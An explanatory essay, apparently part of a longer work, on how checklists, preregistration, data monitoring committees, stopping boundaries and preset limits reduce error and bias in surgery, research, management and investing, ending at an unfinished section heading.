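Researchers can separate a checklist's effect from a general trend by introducing the checklist in different departments at different times, in random order. On any given date, they can then compare departments that have the checklist with those still waiting for it. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that did this with five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals.

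Complications followed 19.9% of operations before the checklist was introduced and 12.4% afterwards. The rate was 11.5% when staff completed all three parts of the checklist. The two later figures imply a rate of about 15% when staff skipped some or all of it. That is well below 19.9%, so either partial use helped or something else was also reducing complications. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

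Orthopaedic surgery rose from 33% to 55% of operations during the study. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and for the passage of time, and still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. The margin of error is probably wider than they report, because they randomized five specialties rather than thousands of patients and did not calculate how similar outcomes were within each specialty. Their study is still better evidence than the eight-hospital study that the surgical checklist works, because a general decline in complications could less easily explain the result.

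### When hospitals have to adopt a checklist

In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied hospitals across Ontario, where adopting the surgical checklist was mandatory. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, reports that they compared 109,341 patients who had surgery before the checklist was adopted with 106,360 who had it afterwards. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes that deaths fell by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant.

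The study included so many patients that it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals. Suppose that one patient in 200 died before the checklist. If nothing changed, about 530 would die in the second period, and chance would typically move the difference between the two periods by about 33 deaths. Halving the death rate would prevent about 265 deaths, far more than chance could plausibly explain. An 8.5% reduction would prevent about 45, which could be a small real benefit or chance.

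The difference between the two studies may come from how the hospitals adopted the checklist. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from management, and a full-time data collector. Each also learned about its weak points before it started. In Michigan, every unit wanted to take part and chose when to begin. A hospital required to adopt a checklist may hand out the form without the training or enthusiasm.

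But Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer countries, where the drop could be due to chance. If Ontario's hospitals already did most of what the checklist requires, even willing adoption would not have saved many lives. The eight-hospital study may also have overestimated the benefit. The Ontario comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

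Studies elsewhere have produced mixed results. An Australian study found a 23% fall in deaths over five years, while an Italian one found 27% fewer deaths within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30 days. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including one of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries.

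### Simulated emergencies

Routine checklists are used when the team can pause, while crisis checklists are for emergencies such as cardiac arrest, which any one doctor sees rarely and must handle under stress. A trial that Alex Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013 gives the clearest evidence that a checklist can help under time pressure. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trial worked.

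Seventeen operating teams went through 106 emergencies in a simulated operating room. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with checklists and the other half from memory. Doctors watched the recordings and scored whether the teams completed 47 key steps. The teams missed 6% of the steps with checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with checklists. Because each team was compared with itself, differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result.

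The trial measured completed steps, so it is unknown how many real patients the checklists would have saved. The reviewers could see from the recordings whether a team was using a checklist, although an outside doctor who did not know the hypothesis rescored a sample. Every scenario was an emergency, so the trial shows that checklists help under pressure, but not that they help more than in calm conditions. A larger benefit under pressure is plausible because stress makes it harder to pay attention and recall information. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* makes this argument and describes a similar study on a simulated surgical ward, where a written aid reduced omitted steps from 33% to 10%.

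Checklists did not help in every simulation. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomized study that simulated emergencies in primary care, with staff in their own clinics, and found that checklists made no significant difference. Many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a mask, and staff used the adrenaline injector incorrectly 76% of the time. A reminder to inject adrenaline is of little help to staff who can't use the injector correctly. According to the study, earlier simulations relied on volunteers, who may be more willing to use a checklist than other staff.

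Even among Arriaga's volunteers, some started with the checklist and then put it down during the crisis. Others asked who should read it aloud, and whether to use it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. The checklist specified the steps but did not answer these questions, and Gawande and colleagues concluded that teams need training as well as the checklist.

### Ticked boxes

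A hospital's staff records may be an inaccurate measure of checklist use. In studies of hand washing, staff's reports of their own behavior correlated poorly with what observers saw. Matching Michigan did not ask units to report how well they followed its practices, because it had no way to ensure the answers were reliable.

Ticking a box takes a second, while a proper briefing interrupts several busy people. If managers count only the ticks, staff have a reason to tick the box even when they skip the briefing. An item such as "the team discussed possible problems" is also harder to check afterwards than a sponge count.

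Some records show that staff did not always complete every step. In Norway, nurses' records showed that teams used all three parts of the checklist in 73% of operations. In the eight hospitals, staff completed all six tracked steps for only 57% of patients, even after they adopted the checklist. *Surgical checklists* (2013) found that evaluations were overwhelmingly positive but that hospitals sometimes used the checklist poorly.

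When compliance records are unreliable, a hospital that reports full compliance but sees no fall in deaths cannot tell whether the steps do not work or staff did not do them. The Michigan programme reduced this problem by having colleagues intervene when someone skipped a step, and by having infection specialists from outside the unit count the infections. Its researchers did not measure how often staff followed the five practices, but they could tell whether infections had fallen without relying on ticked boxes.

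### Omissions and motives

Most of this evidence is about people who forget a step or fail to tell one another something important. Nobody on an operating team wants the patient to miss an antibiotic, so a reminder can be enough. But a reminder does little for someone who remembers all the facts and interprets them in favour of a preferred answer.

Of these studies, the Michigan one came closest to involving a conflict of motives, because a doctor in a hurry might have wanted to skip the sterile drapes. A colleague could then stop the procedure, and this safeguard worked for a step that anyone in the room could see. The fifth practice, removing unnecessary lines, depended more on judgment, and the programme had staff discuss it every day instead of setting a fixed rule.

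None of these studies gave staff a reason to prefer one reading of ambiguous evidence and then tested whether a checklist changed their judgment. Medical researchers have dealt with that problem more directly. Those who hope a treatment works now register which outcomes a trial will measure before they see the results.

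## Registering outcomes and analyses before a study is run

Medical researchers and psychologists shared a fixed cutoff for statistical significance long before they were asked to register their plans. By convention, a result is significant if its *p*-value is below .05, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment had no effect. This cutoff should limit false positives, findings of an effect that does not exist, to one in 20 tests of ineffective treatments. It often failed to do so because researchers could see their data before deciding which outcome, analysis or sample to apply it to.

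### How a fixed cutoff fails

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used this freedom in *False-Positive Psychology* to get a statistically significant result that was impossible. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles song had made students nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (*p* = .040). The participants were real, the statistical methods were legitimate, and everything in the write-up was true, but it left out the choices that had produced the result.

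They then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice would still find one.

| What the researcher can choose after seeing the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
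| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

With all four freedoms, a researcher studying a useless treatment is more likely than not to find an effect.

Simmons and colleagues attribute researchers' choice of favorable analyses to ambiguity and the wish for a significant result, not to dishonesty, and they cite Kunda's review of motivated reasoning. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers who discarded unusually slow reactions disagreed on what counted as too slow. Some discarded a percentage, from the slowest 2.5% to the slowest 10%, and others set a fixed limit between one and five seconds. Any of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely settle on the one that gives the best result. An AI developer could do the same if it chose among several tests of a model after seeing the scores.

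### Looking at the data more than once

Choosing when to stop collecting data seems the most harmless of these freedoms. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug on 200 patients and checks the results after 100 and again after 200. Let *Z*₁ be the difference between treated and untreated patients in the first hundred, divided by its standard error. Since the drug does nothing, *Z*₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it falls outside ±1.96, the limit for significance, 5% of the time. Let *W* be the same measure for the second hundred alone. The result for all 200 patients is then

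*Z*₂ = (*Z*₁ + *W*)/√2

which is significant if *Z*₁ + *W* falls outside ±2.77. If the first hundred showed no difference at all (*Z*₁ = 0), the chance of this is only 0.6%. But if they gave a near miss of 1.5, *W* only has to exceed 1.27, and the chance is 10%. Taking all the possible first results together, the second look adds 3.3 percentage points, so the false positive rate is 8.3% instead of 5%. Two unrelated tests would give 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The true figure is a little lower because both looks include the first hundred patients.

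The false-positive rate keeps rising with more looks at the data. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson showed doctors that ten looks raise it to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A researcher who kept testing indefinitely would be certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there were no real effect.

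McPherson proposed that researchers fix the number and timing of their looks at the data in advance and apply a stricter cutoff at each, so that they can look early without raising the overall false-positive rate. With ten looks, a cutoff of 1.07% at each keeps that rate at 5%.

### What changed when researchers had to declare their outcomes

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's outcomes and analyses before anyone knows the results. In medicine, researchers name a primary outcome, which they will use to judge the treatment, and usually several secondary outcomes. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and several years later many leading journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

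Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

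Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in almost half of these trials, which is not far below the earlier rate.

But all the trials began registering at about the same time, so the comparison has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of hospital checklists. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials were more likely to compare new drugs with existing ones, which is a harder test than a placebo, and found that about 60% used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary care had improved, which would reduce the benefit a new treatment could add. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

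Another possible explanation is that the earlier trials in their list more often judged a drug by signs such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. This can explain only part of the drop, because by a rough count, 7 of the 14 earlier trials whose primary outcome was illness or death found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

Evidence from elsewhere in medicine is also mixed. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covered 35 fertility trials in four leading journals. The share with no significant primary result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, although the first period had only five trials. Registration had become standard long before this rise, so such rates can rise for other reasons. An unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys compared medical journals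 before and after they required registration and found no change in the pattern of *p*-values near the cutoff. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive heart trials, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

### Registered reports

Some psychology journals go further and publish registered reports. For these, the journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

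The 96% success rate is suspicious in itself. A well-designed study might have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, only about 80% of such studies would succeed. Either researchers were adjusting their analyses or failed studies were going unpublished, and probably both.

The 44% is harder to interpret. In a registered report, the researcher commits to an analysis plan and the journal commits to publishing whatever the result, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of honest analysis from that of publishing every result. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, for example when they want to replicate someone else's surprising finding. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible part of the explanation.

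Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, is a useful comparison because most scientists think there is nothing to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report that 16% of results were significant in studies on a parapsychology registry, compared with 46.6% in unregistered experiments published over the same period. If psychic abilities do not exist, better hypotheses cannot explain the higher figure. Selective publication could still explain it, because the unregistered studies all came from journals.

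### Outcomes dropped and added

Researchers may not report the outcomes they declared. Outcome switching means replacing declared outcomes with others, usually without telling the reader. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to report every declared outcome and explain any change.

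| | Declared in advance | Not reported anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 19 |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 367 |

The 67 trials dropped 386 declared outcomes and added 365 new ones without disclosure, an average of more than five additions per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, so the trials' researchers could have avoided almost all of these faults with a few sentences of explanation.

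Some switches happen because a trial may measure a dozen secondary outcomes and a journal article has limited space, not because researchers want to make the treatment look better. But Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials where researchers could check, and the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate.

The registry made the switches visible, but this had little effect on the journals. Goldacre and colleagues found faults in 58 of the 67 trials and sent a correction letter about each. The journals published 23. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter it received, as did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which said it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. A public commitment restrains people only if someone checks whether they kept it and can make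 them respond.

### Registration without a detailed plan

A registry entry can also be too vague to limit what a researcher reports. An economist who registers a trial of cash payments to poor families with "household welfare" as the outcome can later report income, spending, savings or school attendance without contradicting the entry. A pre-analysis plan removes this vagueness by specifying how the researcher will measure each outcome, which data to exclude and which statistical model to use.

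Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, tested whether the extra detail in a pre-analysis plan matters. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, too many results will lie just past the 5% cutoff and too few just short of it. Registered and unregistered trials had almost the same pattern. Among registered trials, however, trials with a full plan had a smaller share of significant results near the cutoff, by about 10 percentage points.

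This fits the view that a criterion has to be precise to reduce bias, but does not prove it, because economists who write a full plan may be more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as registered if it was entered at any time before it ended, and a researcher who registers halfway through may already have seen some results. Only 29 of the articles reported on trials registered before they began, but these articles also had a cluster of results just past the cutoff.

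### Departures from the plan

Detailed plans are also easy to depart from. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed and found that 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. In 18%, researchers changed the direction of a prediction, for example from a rise to a fall.

Newer studies suggest that researchers still commonly depart from their registered plans, often without disclosing it. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) found unregistered hypotheses in more than two-thirds of preregistered articles in sports science. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that only four of the articles checked (28%) had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. Departures also occur in meta-analyses, where researchers can often read the studies' results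 before writing the plan. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco et al., 2025) found a median of eight undisclosed departures. *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* (2024) found that researchers who had changed their outcomes said so in only 17% of cases.

Peer reviewers rarely catch these changes. In an analysis of 201 preregistered articles with public review histories, cited in the sports science study, only 18% of the reviewers and editors mentioned the preregistration.

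Departing from the registered plan can also improve a study, for example when equipment fails, participants drop out, or the data violate an assumption of the planned analysis. The autism review argues that researchers should be free to make such changes if they disclose them, since readers can then judge how demanding the test still was.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, disputes this, arguing that preregistration stops helping readers make that judgment once deviations are allowed. This is a real difficulty, because the 5% error rate applies to a procedure that the researcher would have followed whatever the data looked like. If the plan is in effect "do this unless I see a reason not to", nobody knows its error rate, even when the reason is good and the researcher reports it.

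As a partial remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers who exclude some observations also report the result with them included, and that those who adjust for a factor such as a father's age also report the unadjusted result. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the exclusion or adjustment. An organization that overrides a fixed rule could likewise publish the decision the rule would have produced.

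### Letting someone else read the results

Researchers running a medical trial often can't wait until the end to check the results, because the treatment may be killing patients. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, typically made up of doctors and statisticians with no other connection to the trial. The sponsor convenes the committee, which reviews the interim data and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024).

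Investigators usually don't see a trial's interim results. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a trial of a breathing treatment for acute lung failure in which an independent statistician prepared the interim results and sent them to the committee. The investigators would learn of them only if the committee found clear evidence that the treatment was harmful. Investigators who haven't seen the interim results can't stop a trial when those results suit them or change its outcomes to fit the trend.

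The committee also uses a stopping boundary, a preset level of evidence that applies McPherson's idea of a stricter cutoff for early looks. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes three well-known kinds. The Pocock boundary uses the same cutoff at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires a very small *p*-value at each interim look and leaves the final cutoff almost unchanged.

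*Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* describes a trial that used the last of these. Its committee looked at the results once, after half the planned patients, and the boundary for benefit was a *p*-value of .005. By the same method as before, one such look raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 5.2%, whereas a look at the ordinary cutoff raises it to 8.3%. Using a boundary can also add little to the sample size. In simulations for *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary increased the largest sample needed from 500 to at most 519.

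### Where the boundary leaves room for judgment

Crossing a boundary does not usually stop a trial automatically. In a trial of blood sugar control described in *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the committee's statistician compares deaths in the two groups halfway through, without knowing which group got which treatment. If the *p*-value is below .017, the statistician repeats the comparison, adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start. The committee learns which group is which only if the difference is still significant at that level. It then judges whether the data show clear harm and whether to recommend stopping.

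This rule sets when the monitoring committee must consider stopping the trial, but its members choose what to recommend. They can consider information that a *p*-value doesn't include, such as a new result from another trial. The trial's leaders can reject the recommendation, but they must then inform the ethics committee and meet the monitoring committee.

Some trials, such as the sepsis trial, set a boundary for stopping early for benefit but leave stopping for harm to the committee's judgment. This makes sense if the main temptation is to declare success too early, and if patients could die while the committee waits for a preset level of proof of harm. By contrast, *Women's Health Initiative Strong and Healthy Pragmatic Physical Activity Intervention Trial* describes an exercise trial in older women in which the board set no boundary for stopping early because of heart benefits. The board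 expected such benefits because of earlier research, and thought a definitive answer was worth more than an early, less certain one.

Regulators increasingly want to see how committees reach such judgments. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 draft guidance advises committees to keep minutes of every meeting, which the agency can request after the trial. RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors* reports that a draft international guideline from 2025 would have sponsors of trials that change course partway submit records of the committee's deliberations.

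The case for boundaries is partly mathematical, because they limit false positives whenever the committee follows them. Using an independent committee depends more on the plausible assumption that people with nothing to gain from a treatment will read its results more fairly, and these protocols and guidelines do not test that assumption. The sponsor chooses the committee and may hope to work with its members again. But members who did not start the trial have no past decision to defend, unlike a manager deciding whether to abandon a failing project they started.

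## Preset limits and the decision to abandon a failing project

Managers who start a project often have to judge later whether it has failed, and concluding that it has means admitting that they chose badly. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. The psychologist Barry Staw published the classic experiment on it in 1976.

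Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial executive. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that another executive had already made this choice. All the students then read that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much of this $20 million the chosen division got on average.

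| | The division did well | The division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Students who had made the first choice themselves gave the failing division $3.6 million more than students who had not. A struggling division may need more research money, so giving it more is not necessarily a mistake, but that need was the same for both groups and does not explain the difference.

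The finding is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, one from 2021 that failed and one from 2022 that had mixed results.

Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their earlier decision, but there are many other explanations. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled the research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and grouped the causes into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressure, and organizational structure. People are more likely to continue if they have already spent a lot, if the project is nearly finished, if they were responsible for starting it, or if failure threatens their self-image. Of these, a spending limit directly addresses only past spending. A manager whose reputation depends on the project will have the same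 reason to dispute the limit, once the project reaches it, as to continue the project.

### When carrying on is the right decision

Money that a company has already spent should not affect its decision whether to finish a project, because the money is gone either way. Suppose a company has spent $8 million on software that it expected to cost $10 million and earn $15 million. It now expects the software to earn only $5 million. Finishing the software would cost another $2 million, so the company should finish it, because it would lose $5 million overall instead of the $8 million it would lose by stopping now. An outsider who saw only the falling forecasts might call this escalation.

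The bias can still enter through the estimates. If the software needs another $6 million, finishing it is a mistake, but the manager who started it is the person most likely to believe a lower estimate.

Continuing a project that will probably fail can also be worthwhile if spending a little more will show whether it can succeed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new product can find a market. If it can, each quarter on sale has a 50% chance of revealing that, and success is worth $8 million. Each quarter costs $1 million.

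| Quarters without success | Chance that the product can succeed | Chance that the next quarter shows it | Expected gain from one more quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | $1.6 million |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | $1.0 million |
| 2 | 14% | 7% | $0.6 million |

The first quarter is worth its cost, the second only breaks even, and the third is a waste of money. The company can work this out before it starts and set a limit of one or two quarters. A manager who still puts the chance at 40% after two bad quarters will want a third quarter, and then a fourth for the same reason.

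Economists call a small investment that buys the right to decide later a real option. In *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, Zardkoohi (2004) examined the worry that companies would keep such options open too long. He argued that escalation is likely mainly in organizations other than ordinary profit-making companies, and that making the best use of an option requires flexibility about when to exercise it. A fixed deadline removes some of that flexibility. In the example, news that a competitor had just gone bankrupt might justify continuing for a third quarter, which the original calculation ruled out.

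### Setting a limit beforehand

Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin tested preset limits in 1979 with a game in which people spent more of their own money the longer they held out for a prize. People who told the experimenter their limit before they began spent less than people who set no limit. People also spent less if they had to actively choose to continue than if the game continued until they stopped it.

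Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies. The three that worked best were setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, making a bad outcome less threatening to the person deciding, and judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out (process accountability).

Judging managers by results can make it sensible for them to continue a failing project even when that is bad for the company. Suppose another year of a project would cost $2 million and has a 10% chance of earning $5 million. The company can expect to lose $1.5 million by continuing. But if a failed project would end the manager's career, continuing gives her a 10% chance of keeping it, while closing the project now gives her none. She has less to gain from continuing if she knows that the board will ask how she weighed the evidence and will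 not punish her for a reasonable decision that failed.

Targets may work less well when managers set their own. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased toward keeping it, and the experiments tested five ways to reduce that bias.

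Neither giving the executives better information nor having them commit at launch to their own decision rule helped much. Bringing in a new person to make the final decision worked best, followed closely by committing the executives to a rule that had already been set for them. None of the five methods removed the bias completely.

The weak effect of the executives' own rules seems to conflict with the success of minimum targets in Simonson and Staw's study. The tasks and participants differed, and either difference could explain the results. Another plausible explanation is that the executives wrote their own rules. Unlike the participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment, a manager who writes a stopping rule for her own product knows which verdict she will want and can set the threshold low enough to get it.

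Investors often set limits that already reflect the bias. *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices* (De Winne, Palan and Luong, 2026) examines the orders that private investors placed with their brokers. Investors whose shares had lost value were more likely to set a selling price at or above what they had paid, and to leave the order open until it was filled or cancelled. Someone who bought a share at $100 that is now worth $80 might place an order to sell at $100. This limit is precise and automatic, but it commits the investor to keep the share until its price returns to $100.

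### Stopping too early

Limits can also make people give up on a project worth finishing. Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people set a mental budget for a project, track what they spend, and stop when the budget runs out, even if the next dollar would bring in more than a dollar. He argued that people keep putting money into a failing project mainly when they have set no budget or when their spending is hard to track.

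In the software project, a preset budget of $8 million would have made the company stop when spending another $2 million would have earned it $5 million. The company would have treated money it had already spent as a reason to stop, which is the same mistake as treating it as a reason to continue.

Targets based on results avoid this mistake but can still be too strict. Suppose a company launches 100 products, half good and half bad. First-year sales average 1,200 units for good products and 800 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 200 in each group. Keeping a bad product costs $3 million, and dropping a good one costs $10 million in lost profit.

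| Drop the product if sales are below | Bad products kept | Good products dropped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 25 | 1 | $86 million |
| 880 | 17 | 3 | $79 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8 | $103 million |

The limit of 1,000, halfway between the two averages, produces the fewest mistakes but costs the most because half of those mistakes are expensive. A manager who argued that 1,000 was too strict would be right, although she might say the same just to save her own product. If keeping a bad product cost $10 million and dropping a good one cost $3 million, the best limit would be 1,120 instead of 880. A company that agrees on these costs before the launch doesn't have to judge the manager's motives afterwards.

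### Automatic sell orders and reminders

A manager who has set a good limit may still ignore it. Researchers have studied this problem among investors, because an investor can either write down a selling price and act on it later or have a computer sell at that price. They try to reduce the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value more readily than those that have lost value.

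In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016) had 72 participants trade six imaginary assets over 31 rounds. Each round, an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, ranging from 40% to 60%, but participants did not know which asset had which chance.

Holding on to losing assets was therefore a bad strategy. To take a simpler case, suppose an investor knows that an asset has either a 40% or a 60% chance of rising each round, and thinks both equally likely. If it falls in seven of ten rounds, the odds that its chance of rising is 40% are (0.6/0.4)⁴ to 1, or about 5 to 1. The investor should then expect it to lose about 0.2% per round.

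One group could only buy and sell by hand. A second group also set a lower and an upper price for each asset, and the computer sold the asset when it reached either one. A third group set the same kinds of prices, but the computer only alerted them when an asset reached one and left the sale to them.

The researchers counted each unit an investor held in each round as one chance to sell. For example, an investor who holds five units at a loss for four rounds has 20 chances to sell at a loss. Selling all five in the fourth round uses five of those chances, or a quarter.

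| | By hand only | Automatic orders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to sell at a gain that investors took | 14.1% | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Chances to sell at a loss that investors took | 5.9% | 25.2% | 5.0% |
| Disposition effect (the first minus the second) | 8.2 points | −10.6 points | 8.8 points |

Automatic orders made investors four times as likely to sell at a loss when they had the opportunity, but barely changed how they handled investments that had gained value. Reminders had no detectable effect, even though investors in the reminder group had also written down their selling prices.

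The automatic orders were not binding. Investors could change their limits in any round, turn them off by choosing extreme values, or immediately buy back an asset at the price the computer had just sold it for. The orders only changed what happened if the investor did nothing. This fits the 1979 result that people quit sooner when continuing requires an active choice.

But the automatic sales may not have caused the difference. Seven of the 22 investors analysed in the second group set no limits, and their average disposition effect was −7.8 points, not far from the −12.4 points of those who used both limits. With so few people, this could be chance, or being asked to think about limits may have helped. The reminder group also took part in a separate session, so comparisons with it are weaker than the comparison between the other two groups.

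The investors with automatic orders also did not earn significantly more. But across all participants, those with a larger disposition effect earned less, and Fischbacher and colleagues expect the difference between the groups would show up in earnings if trading went on longer.

### Limits that people can move

Real investors face larger losses and can often move their limits. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) used records from an online broker with 187,521 customers in more than 150 countries, who mostly bet on exchange rates. The broker required customers to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every position, and closed the position automatically at either limit. Until then, customers could move the limits or close the position themselves.

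Some 46% of customers most often planned to accept a smaller loss than the gain they were aiming for. Another 32% most often planned for a larger loss than gain, and the remaining 22% most often set the two limits at equal distances, the broker's default.

Customers often did not keep to these plans. When a position was losing money, their most common response was to move the loss limit further away, so that someone who had planned to stop at a 10% loss might now allow 15%. When a position was gaining, the most common response was to close it before it reached the gain limit. When the typical position was opened, its gain limit was about 4 percentage points further from the opening price than its loss limit, after allowing for borrowed money. By the time it closed, the loss limit was about 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

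Everyone in these records had to set limits, so there is no comparison group without them. Customers left their limits alone on 46% of positions, and they might have held their losing positions even longer if they had never set a limit. The records show that people move limits when they lose money, but movable limits may still be useful.

Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments that ruled out market news as a reason for changing plans. Participants could bet 50 cents on what amounted to a coin toss, up to 26 times, and could stop whenever they liked. Some first had to set a loss limit and a gain limit that they could not change. Of those who then started betting, 84% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains. Participants without limits were instead over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

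The next table shows what each strategy does in a game of only two bets.

| Final result | Stop after a loss | Stop after a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Win $1.00 | 25% | 0% |
| Win $0.50 | 0% | 50% |
| Break even | 25% | 25% |
| Lose $0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| Lose $1.00 | 0% | 25% |

Following the plan and abandoning it both break even on average, so abandoning it does not reduce expected earnings. People who abandon it exchange frequent small losses and an occasional large gain for frequent small gains and an occasional large loss. This is a mistake only if they were right to prefer the first pattern.

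Heimer and colleagues argue that they were. In another experiment, they waited until participants had won or lost the first bet, then asked each for the largest total gain and the largest total loss they would accept. Whether they had won or lost, participants named gains about three times as large as the losses, so they still preferred the original pattern when they thought about the final result. The question may have encouraged this answer by drawing attention away from the last bet. The case is simpler for a company with a failing product because continuing usually loses money on average.

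Some people seemed to know they would not keep to a plan. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting if their limits were binding than if they had no limits. But in another experiment, people were about as willing to start betting with limits they could override as with binding ones, and 81% of those who reached an overridable limit kept betting. Heimer and colleagues call this an illusion of commitment.

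A limit that people can override may therefore do harm by encouraging them to take a risk they would otherwise have refused. The researchers suspect that this happens under a European rule requiring investment firms to notify clients whose portfolio has lost 10% since the start of the quarter. A client may take more risk because of the promised warning, then ignore it when it arrives. Nobody in these experiments received such a notice, but reminders failed in Fischbacher's study, so it is plausible that many clients would ignore one. A board could make the same mistake if it approved a risky project because the plan included a stopping point that the board could later vote to move.

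### Who can change the limit and who judges the project

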